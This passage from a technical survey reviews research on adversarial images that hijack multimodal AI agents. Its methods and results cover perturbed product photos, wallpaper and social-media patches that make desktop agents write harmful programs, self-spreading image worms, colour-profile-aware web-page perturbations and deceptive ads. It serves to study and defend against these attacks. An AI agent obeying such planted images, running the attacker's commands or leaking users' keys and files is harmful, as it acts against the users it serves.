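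Wu and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by asking GPT-4V to describe the altered pictures. With the full method, 71% of its descriptions matched the false one. The share fell to 46% without the second term, and to between 9% and 31% with a single CLIP model instead of four, depending on which CLIP model they used. They also got better results by computing the perturbation on a shrunken copy of the picture. They attribute this to a small picture leaving fewer ways to exploit quirks of the four CLIP models that the target doesn't share. The size at which GPT-4V saw the picture made little difference, whereas Han and colleagues' watermarks lost most of their effect on one model when the page shrank.

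The attack worked less well inside an agent. When GPT-4o wrote its own caption for each picture, 38% of the captions were adversarial and 19% of tasks ended as the attacker intended. When it saw only the screenshot, without captions, the attack succeeded in 10% of tasks. In the preprint, the success rates for GPT-4V were 43% with its own captions and 21% without captions.

A simplified test showed why the screenshot is harder to attack. Wu and colleagues placed four pictures on a blank page and asked the model to pick the one that matched the false description. It picked the perturbed picture in 55% of cases when that picture was large relative to the page and no text described it, but in only 13% when it was small and the page included text describing the original. Accurate text next to a photo therefore gives the agent some protection. Phone apps, which show fewer and larger pictures, may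 be more exposed.

### The agent as a graph

The published version adds a way to trace where in an agent an attack becomes stronger or weaker. Wu and colleagues represent the agent as a graph whose nodes are components, such as the captioner and the main model, and whose edges carry the output of one component to the next. They label each edge with the share of cases in which the content passing along it serves the attacker.

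For the attack on the captioner, the edge from the web page to the captioner has the value 1.00, because the picture is always perturbed. The edge from the captioner to the main model has 0.92. The edge from the main model to the finished task has 0.31. The captioner therefore stopped almost nothing, while GPT-4o turned about a third of the hostile captions into hostile results. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, the three values were 1.00, 0.38 and 0.19. The stronger captioner filtered out more than half of the attacks, but the agent acted on half of those that got through. (The two attacks used different target texts, so this comparison of the last step is rough.)

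Wu and colleagues used the graph to study agents with an extra component that checks the agent's work. Developers add such components because they improve results on ordinary tasks. In a self-reflecting agent, an evaluator reads the whole record of an attempt and judges whether it met the user's request. If it judges the attempt a failure, it writes a comment on what went wrong, and the agent tries again. These tests allowed only one retry. In a tree-search agent, the main model proposes up to three actions at each step, and a value function (another model call) scores them and picks one.

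| Components that receive the false caption | Self-reflecting agent | Tree-search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the main model | 25% | 26% |
| The main model and the checking component | 36% | 38% |
| Only the checking component | 8% | 8% |

Attacks succeeded against the plain agent 31% of the time, so both checks help when they have accurate information. On the first attempt, an evaluator with a true caption approved 18 of those 31 percentage points of attacks, more than half, and sent the rest back. The second attempt added 7 points, for a total of 25%.

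An evaluator with the false caption can approve a wrong purchase or reject a correct one. In the planter example, it reads that the seller's product has five plants and approves the wrong purchase. If the agent had bought the right planter, the evaluator could reject that purchase and write a comment pointing to the seller's product, which the agent would then follow. In the tests, the evaluator approved 21 points of attacks instead of 18, and hostile comments appeared in 6% of tasks instead of none. The second attempt added 15 points. When only the evaluator had the false caption, its hostile comments led an agent that had started correctly to serve the attacker in 8% of tasks.

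A value function fails slightly differently. The main model has to propose less probable actions so that the value function has a choice, and some of those actions happen to suit the attacker. The value function would normally score them low, but it scores them high if the false caption misleads it.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* gives the two increases in relative terms, as 15% and 20%. In absolute terms, they are 5 and 7 percentage points over the plain agent, or about ten and fourteen tasks if each rate covers all 200. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, though all the agents faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between separate samples. The evidence for the mechanism is better than the evidence for the size of its effect, because the numbers on the individual edges move in the direction the explanation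 predicts.

The middle row of the table is the most realistic of the three. Wu and colleagues tested an evaluator with accurate information by giving it a true caption. An operator can't do that because they don't know which captions are false. If the evaluator reads the same captions as the main model, the attacker compromises both with one picture.

### Defences that failed and one that moved the problem

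Wu and colleagues tested four defences on the GPT-4o agent with an open captioner, where the attack had succeeded in 31% of tasks.

The first defense added standing instructions telling the model to ignore commands on the page and to trust the picture over the caption when the two disagreed. This did not lower the rate, and neither did a stricter version that told the model to stop as soon as it noticed such a disagreement. Having GPT-4o reword all untrusted text before the main model read it brought the rate down to 27.5%. Rewording can weaken a command, but it does not correct a false description.

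The fourth defence cut the attack's success rate almost to zero. GPT-4o looked at each picture separately, wrote its own caption and replaced the captioner's text if the two disagreed. But this requires an extra model call for every picture on the page, which developers had used the captioner to avoid. It also makes the agent write its own captions, and the CLIP attack made 38% of such captions adversarial. Wu and colleagues take 38% as the upper limit on what an attacker who knew about the check could achieve.

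Removing the captioner also blocks the attack on it, but in the preprint this cut the share of steps that the GPT-4V agent got right on ordinary tasks from 89% to 65%.

Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o resisted better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a command from the user outranks one in content the model reads. But the two models differ in many other ways that could explain the result. Such training could explain resistance only to captions that contain commands, since a caption that gives the wrong number of plants contains no instruction to rank.

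### Agents built on open models

When the agent runs on an open model, the attacker can compute the perturbation directly on that model. Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a small mock shop and let two agents, one on LLaVA-1.5-7B and one on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, browse it until they bought something. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table gives the share of correct purchases in 630 trials per condition.

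| Product picture | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Projected gradient descent from the clean picture | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| Projected gradient descent from a random start | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Perturbation computed on four CLIP models | 33.1% | 84.5% |

Paredes La Torre defines an attack as successful when the agent buys the product that the attacker promotes, and reports success rates of 53% to 67% for LLaVA and 6.5% to 15.5% for Qwen. But these rates are exactly 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include mistakes that the agents made without any attack and purchases that didn't help the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for pants, the attacker promotes a sweatshirt, and LLaVA clicks on a golf bag. The table supports only the claim that the perturbations reduced the share of correct purchases by 43 to 57 percentage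 points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen.

The study's most striking example is weaker than it looks. LLaVA chose a $7,400 sweatshirt whose photo had been perturbed, but the command was "buy sweater", with no price limit, and the shop's only other products were the pants and the golf bag. An agent looking at an unaltered photo would probably have bought the sweatshirt too.

The CLIP attack did more damage to LLaVA than the attacks computed on LLaVA itself, perhaps because LLaVA-1.5 takes its vision encoder from CLIP. Paredes La Torre attributes Qwen's results to a more robust architecture, but they may be due more to weak attacks. Han and colleagues' watermarks spoiled nearly all the answers of a Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size, although reading a scanned page is a different task from choosing between three products.

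*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested whether a perturbed photo can make an agent exceed a price limit, which the sweatshirt example left open. Agents saw 200 scenes, each with one expensive and one cheap product, and a request that ruled out the expensive one. With unaltered photos, two phone agents built on older open models chose the expensive product in 4% of scenes. With a perturbation of 8/255 on that product's photo, they chose it in 82% and 79%. The attack both raised the probability of a click at the product's coordinates and moved the photo's encoding towards the average encoding of 500 cheap items. When the attack used only one of these methods, the first agent chose the expensive product in less than 50% of scenes.

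A printed price therefore didn't protect these agents, even though text next to the picture had weakened Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack. But Qian and Kang's attacker knew where the product would appear, which a real seller doesn't. The attacker needed the screenshot or a fixed page layout to compute the click. Qian and Kang call the set-up a controlled benchmark, not a claim about live shops.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, removed that advantage and used newer models. Their seller knows that the shop displays five products in a grid, but not which place the product will get or which rivals will appear. There is thus no fixed output to aim for, so the attack works on the model's attention instead. When a vision-language model writes a word, it gives every piece of its input a weight that determines how much that piece contributes. The attack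 maximises the logarithm of the ratio

$$\frac{\text{attention on the seller's picture}}{\text{attention on the whole screenshot}},$$

averaged over the places in the grid, over samples of rival products and over the parts of the model that draw most on the image. If five products share the attention equally, the ratio for each is 0.2. As it approaches 1, the model writes its decision while looking at almost nothing else.

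With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the altered photo led four open models to choose the seller's product in 83.7% of runs on average, compared with 20.7% for the unaltered photo. The averages for individual models and types of prompt ranged from 64% to 99%. An attack that targeted the model's written reasoning instead of its attention reached 61%, and a photo with a visible request to choose the product reached 36%. On a mock booking site with eight listings, where each picture was smaller and came with a rating and a price, the average was 50.5%, compared with 11.2% for unaltered pictures.

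Seip and Hein also ran a version of Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack on these models, and it did no better than the clean photo (19.7%). They used only about half the original budget and a different goal, so this isn't a strict replication, but it suggests that a 2024 attack on an encoder doesn't automatically work on newer models. Their own attack also transferred poorly to two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, where one image computed on three of the models at once stayed within a few points of the clean rate. Since 2024, other researchers have found transfer methods that work better on closed models.

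An attacker doesn't always need the exact model, because many companies adapt an open one for their own agent, and images computed on the open model can also work on the adapted one. Seip and Hein tested such images on four adapted models. On three of them, the success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, it fell by 37 to 46 points, to between 35% and 58%, still well above the clean rate.

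Defensive prompts also offered little protection here. An instruction-hierarchy prompt lowered the attack's success rate by at most 7.5 points. Asking the model to reflect on its choice lowered the rate from 93% to 67% on Qwen3-VL but barely changed it on GLM-4.6V. A filter on the agent's actions would also have trouble detecting the attack, because the agent buys a real product of the type the user requested, and an agent that hadn't been attacked would sometimes buy the same one.

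## Wallpaper and social media images that take over a desktop agent

An agent that operates a whole computer can open programs and run code, so an attacker who controls its output can do far more damage than one who controls a shopping agent, which can only make purchases. Aichberger and colleagues attacked such agents with what they call malicious image patches, which are adversarial patches that appear somewhere on the victim's screen. They presented the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They placed patches in the centre of a desktop wallpaper and in the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. When the agent takes a screenshot that contains the patch, the model writes a complete harmful program in place of its next step, and the action parser runs it.

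The attacker could instead plant a false belief or a new goal and leave the agent to work out the harmful steps, as the seller does in the shopping experiments. Aichberger and colleagues found that this often compromised the agent without producing a working program. If the patch determines every token, the model doesn't need to know how to write the program. The researchers used two target programs. One, 33 tokens long, opens a terminal and starts a command meant to fill the computer's memory with junk. The other, 52 tokens long, opens a browser and goes to a pornographic website, which a real attacker could replace with a site of their own.

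### Five constraints on the patch

The attacker controls only a small part of the screen, not the icons, windows and other posts around it. The screenshots measured 3,239 × 2,159 pixels. The wallpaper patch was 1,000 × 1,000, about a seventh of that area, and the picture in the post was 900 × 900.

The perturbation limit was 25/255, about 1.5 times the 16/255 common in the shopping experiments. On the wallpaper, Aichberger and colleagues lowered the limit steadily from the centre of the patch towards its corners to make the edges less visible, which reduced the average limit to about 3/255. They relied on earlier research for the claim that people don't notice changes of 25/255, and did not test this on viewers.

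Pixel values are whole numbers, so a limit of 3/255 leaves each one only seven options, from three below the original to three above it.

Because the screen parser does not pass gradients, Aichberger and colleagues computed the perturbation on a screenshot with the parser's boxes already drawn. The patch could not overlap these boxes or change them. On a wallpaper, the attacker can choose a spot without boxes. A social network fixes the picture's position, so the attacker would instead try different pictures until the parser drew no box on one. The procedure was designed to return to the last valid version and continue with a small random change if a box appeared on the patch during the computation, but none ever did, probably because the perturbations were too small to affect the parser.

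Finally, the patch has to keep working when the screenshot is shrunk. Aichberger and colleagues handled this with a differentiable approximation of the resizing. But all their screenshots were the same size, so their results don't cover victims with different screen sizes. That could matter a lot, given how much resizing weakened Han and colleagues' watermarks.

The computation stopped once the model gave every token of the target a probability above 99%. That is less certain than it sounds, because the probabilities multiply:

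$$0.99^{33}\approx 0.72,\qquad 0.99^{52}\approx 0.59.$$

A model that only just meets the threshold would write the shorter program 72% of the time and the longer one 59% of the time, if it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature, and these figures apply at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always writes the most probable token, so each target token only needs to be slightly more probable than any other token.

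### From one screen to many

The experiments were run in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment of 154 Windows tasks. The agent used the 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model family from 2024 that newer models have overtaken. The agent's action parser accepts any Python code. An attack counted as successful if the model's output exactly matched the target program, whether or not the program then did any damage. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an end-to-end success rate of 20.3% in 600 online cases with patches on web pages, although another of its measures reached 84.5%.

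Aichberger and colleagues began with the easiest case, a patch computed for a single request on a single screen. Computing the patch took 600 steps for the wallpaper and 3,000 for the post, and every attack succeeded on the request and screen it was made for. On the same screen with 12 new requests, such as setting a timer or drawing a red circle in Paint, the four patches succeeded in 57% to 100% of cases at temperature 0 and 31% to 66% at temperature 1. None of them worked on new screens.

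A likely reason for the difference is how much of the model's input changes. A new request changes little of the text, because the request is only a sentence or two out of roughly 4,000 to 5,200 tokens. A new screen changes the pixels around the patch and the parser's list, which had 18 entries for the desktop and 62 for the social network.

Aichberger and colleagues addressed this by computing each patch on many combinations of request and screen at once. At each step they drew eight random pairs from 12 requests and 12 screens, and they ran 20,000 steps for the wallpaper and 28,000 for the post. They then tested the patches on 12 other requests combined with 12 other screens. In a further test, they also replaced the screen parser with one that finds different elements and describes them differently.

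| Patch and program | New requests and screens, temperature 0 | The same, temperature 1 | New parser as well, temperature 0 | The same, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, memory | 100% | 89% | 59% | 36% |
| Wallpaper, website | 100% | 90% | 40% | 24% |
| Post, memory | 100% | 75% | 62% | 29% |
| Post, website | 100% | 84% | 98% | 71% |

The results in the first two columns are very high, but the new screens closely resembled the old ones. On the desktop, only the icons' positions changed, and no icon covered the patch. On the social network, the posts further down changed, but the altered post was always at the top of the feed. The patch therefore stayed in the same place, which probably helped a great deal, since Bailey and colleagues' patches worked far less well when they could appear anywhere.

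With the new parser, changing the requests again had almost no effect on the success rate, but changing the screens did. The wallpaper patch for the memory program succeeded in 78% of cases at temperature 0 on the screens used to compute it, and in about 60% on new ones. The 98% in the last row is harder to explain, because the website program is longer and should be harder to produce. Each row describes a single patch, so some of the variation between rows may be due to chance in how each patch was computed.

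A patch in a social media post also has to work when the agent's input includes a record of several earlier steps. To test this, the researchers started the agent on a desktop with no open windows and asked it to summarise the latest content on the social network. It usually reached the site in one to ten steps. They then placed the patch on the 24 social media screenshots and let the model respond. On the 12 new screens at temperature 0, the memory program appeared in 67% of cases and the website program in 42%, compared with 100% for both without the earlier steps. At temperature 1, the rates were 45% and 38%, but the agent reached the site in only one run out of five. An operator who wants a reliable agent would therefore choose a low temperature, at which the attack also works better on the whole.

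In this test, too, the researchers added the patch directly to the screenshots. They did not report uploading a patch to a social network, and social networks often recompress images, which changes pixel values.

### Three Llama models and a fourth

All these patches targeted one model. Aichberger and colleagues also computed a single wallpaper patch, for the memory program, on three Llama 3.2 models together: the 11-billion-parameter model in its base and instruction-tuned versions, and the 90-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version. Using several models evidently took longer, at about 74,000 steps, but did not make the patch less effective. On new requests and screens, it succeeded against all three in 100% of cases at temperature 0 and in 93% to 96% at temperature 1.

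They then tried the patch on the base version of the 90-billion-parameter model, which they had left out when computing it. The success rate was 0% at every temperature, even on the requests and screens used to compute the patch. Few tests of transfer would be more favourable, since the patch worked on the instruction-tuned version of the same model and on both versions of the smaller model in the same family.

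The patch did make the target program slightly more probable on the fourth model. But the attack needs 33 exact tokens, so a slight improvement doesn't help. Even if a model gave each target token a probability of 50%, it would write the whole program only about once in nine billion attempts. Partial transfer can still help a seller who only needs to create a false impression of a product. Other groups had found the same limit with other models, and this report discusses the reasons alongside attacks on closed models.

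The wallpaper attack is strong when the attacker has the parameters of the victim's model, but in these experiments it failed without them. Seip and Hein's product photos mostly kept working on adapted versions of an open model, but they only had to draw attention to a picture. A patch that has to make the model output an exact program might stop working after the same retraining.

### One in a million

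Aichberger and colleagues accept that the attack works only if the victim's agent captures the patch and runs a model that the patch targets. But they argue that even a tiny overall success rate can matter. If agents that operate computers became as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems, which attackers could use for further attacks.

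The multiplication is correct, but the rate is itself a product of several others. With N users,

$$\text{victims}=N\times e\times m\times s,$$

where e is the share of users whose agent captures the picture, m is the share of those whose agent runs a targeted model, and s is the success rate when both conditions hold. Suppose there are 300 million users, one agent in 10,000 captures the picture, 2% of those run a targeted model, and the attack works half the time. Then

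$$300{,}000{,}000\times 0.0001\times 0.02\times 0.5=300.$$

Only the last factor has some experimental support. The 42% and 67% measured after several steps of normal work are close to one half, although they are based on matching text and assume that the post is at the top of the feed. The other factors are invented for the example, and m matters most. If the agents used by hundreds of millions of people run on models whose parameters the attacker can't get, and patches don't transfer to those models, m and the number of victims are both zero.

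A rate of one in a million can also mislead because people whose agents run the same model share the same weakness, so compromises would cluster among them rather than spread evenly over all users. A widely seen picture could compromise far more than hundreds of systems if a popular agent ran on an open model, but might compromise none if no popular agent did. The scale argument is therefore stronger as a warning about building popular agents on open models than as a claim about agents in general.

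Repetition helps the attacker, because an agent takes a new screenshot at every step and may capture the same wallpaper many times in a day. If a patch had a 1% chance of working on each screenshot, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 39% chance of working at least once in 50 screenshots. In practice the attempts are not independent, and an open window may cover the wallpaper for most of the session.

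For now, Aichberger and colleagues advise people to avoid such agents or to run them only in isolated environments, such as virtual machines without sensitive data. They also propose a separate verifier that has access to the user's request and the planned action but not the screen.

### A picture that agents pass on

The same researchers warn that a patch could make the agent like, comment on or share the post that contains it, so that other people's agents capture the picture and share it in turn. This would be a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. A patch could also send the agent to the attacker's website, where the attacker can use the whole page for more patches and written instructions.

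In their conclusion, they call this the first demonstration of a worm for such agents, but they leave the systematic study to future work. They tested only whether a model writes one of two fixed programs when a patch is on the screen. In their experiments, no agent shared a post and no picture passed between agents.

Some of the missing steps look feasible. If the altered post is always at the top of the feed, the share button is in a predictable place, and a program that clicks it would be no longer than the ones they tested. Sharing an existing post also leaves the picture as it is, so the patch would have to survive the network's compression only once. But a worm has to meet a stricter condition than a single attack does. Every compromised agent must on average compromise more than one other. If 50 agents capture each shared post, 2% of them run a targeted model and the attack works half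 the time, then each victim produces

$$50\times 0.02\times 0.5=0.5$$

new ones. An outbreak that starts with 300 victims would add about 300 more in total and then die out. A success rate that is high enough for the scale argument can thus be too low for a worm.

### "Agent Smith"

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had already shown an image spreading between agents in a simulation. The agents all ran on LLaVA-1.5, and each had its own personality, a memory of recent chats and an album of up to ten pictures. In every round, the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair wrote a short plan, retrieved the picture from its album that best matched the plan, and sent the picture to its partner with a question. The partner answered and stored the picture in its own album.

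These agents therefore normally pass pictures on, and the attacker only has to make them choose the malicious one. Gu and colleagues computed a picture with three properties: the retrieval step selects it whatever the plan is, the agent that sends it asks a predetermined harmful question, and the agent that receives it gives a predetermined harmful answer. To compute it, they summed a loss for each property over 512 chat records from a population of agents that was not under attack. The perturbation covered either the whole picture, with a budget such as 8/255, or only a thin border.

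They modelled the spread like that of a disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the chance that a carrier infects the partner it questions, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round because newer ones push it out of the album. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta\,c\,(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c.$$

The division by two is there because an agent asks the question in only half of its chats. If β is greater than 2γ, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, 75% of the agents end up as carriers. At the same β, the picture disappears if γ is 0.4 or more. In line with this, smaller albums slowed the spread. At round 16, 44% to 56% of agents showed the harmful behaviour when albums held only two pictures, compared with 78% to 90% when they held ten.

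In a population of 256 agents, one infected agent was enough to infect nearly all the others within 24 rounds. Pictures with a written instruction to do the same infected none. The largest simulation had a million agents, and almost all of them produced the harmful text within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's title accurately credits this to a single image, but Gu and colleagues placed copies of it in 1,024 albums at the start to save computation. By their formula, starting from one album would have taken about 14 more rounds, so the shortcut does little to weaken the result.

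More importantly, the agents in that simulation all ran on the same model. Gu and colleagues also tested a mixed population, half on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP, and the image infected almost all the agents in both halves, but they had computed it using both models. Like the patch for three Llama models, this result shows that one image can work against several known models, but not that it can work against an unknown one.

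Unlike Aichberger and colleagues, they tested ordinary damage to the picture. When the simulation randomly resized, flipped and compressed the picture, the share of infected agents still climbed to around 90%. To achieve this, the attackers included the same kinds of damage when computing the perturbation and used larger perturbation budgets, such as 32/255. A social media patch might survive an upload in the same way, but it would be easier to see.

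The simulated chats were a convenient model of interaction and did not copy any product. Gu and colleagues suggested that such an attack could reach agents that work from screenshots, for instance through an app icon. The wallpaper experiments have since confirmed that a screenshot can be used to take over an agent, but not that the attack can spread.

### Defences against spreading images

Later research on "Agent Smith" has concentrated on stopping the spread. In *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a few protected agents check their own answers for harmful content. When they find some, they compute a harmless "cure" picture that the retrieval step ranks above the hostile one, and the cure then spreads from album to album by the same route. With 4 protected agents out of 128, more than 95% of infected agents recovered. However, the cure arrives late, and 84% to 92% of the agents had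 been infected at some point by round 32. When an attacker computed a new hostile picture from the cure, that picture caused a second wave of infections with a lower peak than the first.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that agents treated with the cure still keep retrieving a single picture, though a harmless one. In their method, each agent privately simulates future chats between several invented personalities. If the personalities keep choosing the same picture and saying much the same thing, the agent treats itself as infected. It then deletes its newest picture or, if the infection is older, searches the album by repeatedly splitting it in half. In their tests, at most 5.47% of agents were ever infected, compared with more than 95% without the defence. The defence requires extra model calls for every agent.

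Both groups worked with 128 agents in the chat simulation that Gu and colleagues designed, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both the attack and the defence would need changes for other systems. Neither defence would carry over directly to a social network, because a desktop agent captures whatever is on the screen. Both defences rely on the agent choosing pictures from an album, where a cure can outrank the hostile picture or the agent can delete it.

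## Web pages whose pixels trigger commands

Aichberger and colleagues tested their patches on saved screenshots and checked only what the model wrote. On a live web page, the browser and the display change the pixels before the agent captures them. After the model responds, the action parser and the operating system still have to carry out what it wrote. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) addresses the pixel changes before the capture, and *AgentHijack* (Liu and colleagues) measures how many attacks fail after the capture.

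### Why the screenshot differs from the page

A browser turns a page's source code into a grid of pixel values. The computer then converts these values using the monitor's colour profile, a file that describes how that type of monitor shows colours, and the screenshot records the converted values. For example, pure red on an ordinary web page changes from (255, 0, 0) to roughly (234, 51, 35) when converted for the wide-colour screens on many Apple computers, which adds some green and blue.

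A perturbation of a few brightness levels goes through the same conversion. If it raises only the red value of a pixel, the screenshot may show a smaller rise in red with slight changes in green and blue, or, after rounding, no change. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this conversion in a paper presented at EMNLP, a language processing conference. They computed perturbations on screenshots, as Aichberger and colleagues had done, and then added them to the pixels of the page. The success rate was 0% on all five models.

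None of these attacks survived, which is a little surprising because a smooth colour conversion keeps the direction of most changes. The strict goal probably contributed, since the model had to write a click at one exact pair of coordinates and a single wrong digit counted as a failure. Colour conversion doesn't stop every attack. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't account for colour profiles, yet some of their patches worked on live pages in virtual machines, perhaps because a virtual screen has no unusual profile.

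The software that converts the colours doesn't pass gradients, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the conversion for each monitor. They used a U-Net, which takes in an image and produces another of the same size. They added random changes to web pages, converted the results with the monitor's profile, and trained the network on 16,240 pairs of images from before and after the conversion. The attacker doesn't need to own the monitor, because profiles for many types of monitor are publicly available.

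The network is needed only to compute the perturbation. The tests used the actual colour profiles. The extra step added about two minutes on a single graphics card for each page and monitor.

### One perturbation for several requests and monitors

The attacker in *WebInject* either owns the page or has broken into it, and has the parameters of the model behind the agent. The aim is to make the model write one chosen action, such as a click at a particular point. The attacker doesn't know how the user will word the request, which monitor the agent uses or what the agent did before it reached the page. Wang and colleagues include all three in the loss. They look for the perturbation that solves

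$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{p}\sum_{d}\sum_{h}-\log \Pr\big(a^{*}\mid p,\;r(N_d(I_d+\delta)),\;h\big)$$

within the budget. Here p is a likely request, d a monitor and h a list of earlier actions. I_d is the page as the browser draws it for that monitor, N_d is the network that imitates the colour conversion, r is a form of resizing that passes gradients, and a* is the action the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues filled the histories with three to five actions chosen at random, since an outsider can't see what a real agent has done.

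Monitors also differ in size, so part of a perturbation made for a large screen would fall outside a small one. For monitors of 4480 × 2520 and 2880 × 1864 pixels, the attack changes only the top-left 2880 × 1864 pixels, which both can show.

The attacker delivers the perturbation with a script that reads the rendered page, changes its pixels and displays the altered image in place of the original. The page's own buttons and links stay on top but are transparent, so visitors can still use them. The change is meant to go unnoticed by visitors, but anyone who inspects the page's code can find the script.

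Control of the page's source code is a strong requirement, and it makes the attack less useful. The owner of a page already decides what each button does and could attach a malicious download to a link that the agent was going to click anyway. The perturbation helps the attacker most when the goal is something the page can't do by itself, such as making the agent press a key combination, or when the agent would have no reason to click where the attacker wants.

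### Results on 712 pages

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 212 real pages and 500 written by GPT-4 Turbo, divided into blogs, shops, education, healthcare and personal portfolios. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote ten requests for each page. The usual target was a click at a randomly chosen point, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted the attack as successful if the model wrote exactly the target action, and did not have software carry it out.

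The average success rate was between 96.3% and 97.5% for all five models, which are open models from 2024 and 2025: UI-TARS-7B, Phi-4-multimodal, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 (4 billion). Real pages were slightly harder to attack, with success rates of 93% to 98% across models and categories, compared with 98% to nearly 100% on synthetic pages. Against Phi-4-multimodal on the synthetic blogs, the attack also worked for nine other actions, including typing text, pressing a key combination and declaring the task finished, with success rates of 98% to 99%.

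For comparison, Wang and colleagues put pop-ups with written instructions on the same pages. These succeeded in 2.5% to 34.5% of cases, depending on the wording and the model. Unlike the pixel attack, a pop-up requires no access to the model's parameters. Other researchers have had much better results with visible text, so the low rates may reflect these particular pop-ups more than written instructions in general.

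To test the perturbation on unseen requests, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to reword each request. The perturbation still worked in 87% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the type of page, so the attack doesn't depend on exact wording. They did not report tests with requests that had a different purpose. Aichberger and colleagues' test was more demanding in this respect, because their new requests were new tasks.

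Most of the results are for a single type of monitor. The success rate fell slightly when Wang and colleagues computed one perturbation for up to five types, three physical and two simulated.

### Advertisements as a way onto trusted pages

An attacker who can't change a page's code may still be able to buy advertising space on it. The attacker would control only the ad's rectangle, but could reach well-known sites that would be hard to break into.

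Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this route in *AdInject*, using visible text and no access to any model. Their advertisements could contain only text, pictures and a link, as on a real advertising platform. The most effective text said that the advertisement was blocking content the agent needed and offered a button to close it, but the button opened the attacker's link. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked.

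In a test that gave agents both a screenshot and a text outline of the page, an agent running on GPT-4o clicked the advertisement in 94% of tasks and one running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 67%. Neither ever clicked an ordinary coffee advertisement, so the wording caused the clicks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model trained to operate graphical interfaces, clicked in 22% to 24% of tasks in a separate benchmark. In one set-up, shrinking the advertisement from 8% of the screen to 4% cut the click rate from 94% to 38%.

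Clicking the malicious advertisement did not usually stop the agent from completing the user's task. The GPT-4o agent completed 46% of tasks with the advertisement and 45% without it, so someone who checked only whether the agent had finished would not have noticed the attack.

A mock server inserted these advertisements into the pages. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that advertising platforms check content loosely, but they did not submit an advertisement to one. An attacker might prefer a perturbation mainly because a reviewer could recognise the deceptive text.

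In *Magnetic Ads*, a student project at the University of Washington, Navot tried to make a normal-looking advertisement attract clicks from AI agents. Many agents have a component that finds the element to click. Navot targeted a small one, a YOLO object detector retrained on about 60 screenshots to find the search bar and three types of shopping button on three websites. The attacker, who has the detector's parameters, labels the advertisement as if it contained a button, then uses projected gradient descent to change only the advertisement's pixels until the detector finds a button there.

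The detector located every type of element inside the advertisement, with confidence above 0.6, when the perturbation budget was about 13/255. Navot judged the changes hard to see on textured pictures and visible on smooth ones. The computation ran on an ordinary laptop.

This is a proof of concept for one component. The test involved no agent and no clicks, and the detector is far smaller than the models that current agents use. Navot reports that a perturbed advertisement kept working in other places and on other pages but stopped working when the screen resolution changed, and gives no success rates for either result. An advertiser often knows the visitor's device before bidding for the space, so it may be able to choose a version for the right resolution. It would still have to know which model the visitor's agent runs.

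### From text on the screen to a changed machine

A click on an advertisement may do little harm by itself. Liu and colleagues chose goals that would matter to the computer's owner, then checked whether the computer had changed.

They defined 15 harmful goals. In five, the agent copies secrets, such as a private login key or the browser's cookies. In another five, it tampers with files, for instance by overwriting a script or adding a line to the terminal's start-up settings. In the last five, it disrupts the user's work, for example by deleting a folder of course notes or stopping a VPN service. All the files and services were test material on isolated machines.

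The patch appeared as a picture of 700 × 500 pixels on one of two types of page: a project page of the sort that programmers publish on GitHub, and a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese blogging site for developers. Meanwhile the agent worked on one of four harmless tasks. It had to write a short "ready" note, record a summary marker for the page, create a work log or note down the installed version of Python. With five models, this gives

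$$15\times 2\times 4\times 5=600$$

combinations, and Liu and colleagues ran each of them once.

All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal and type something, and every harmful goal began the same way. The attacks therefore had to change less of the agent's behavior, and may have succeeded more often than they would against an agent doing something else, such as booking a train.

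Liu and colleagues computed each patch on the model it would attack, changing pixel values by at most about 32 of the 255 brightness levels, twice the budget in *WebInject*. The loss covered only the text of the harmful command, because the attacker doesn't care what else the model writes. The researchers counted successes at three stages. An attack succeeded at the text stage if the model's output contained the whole target text. It succeeded at the action stage if the action parser recognised the harmful action, which meant opening a terminal and entering the command. It succeeded at the last stage if the machine ended up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with the copied key in the attacker's folder.

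| Model (120 cases each) | Target text produced | Accepted as an action | Intended change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 80 | 67 |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| All five | 507 (84.5%) | 282 (47.0%) | 122 (20.3%) |

If every case counted at one stage was also counted at the stage before, about 56% of the target texts led to an accepted action, and about 43% of those actions changed the machine as intended.

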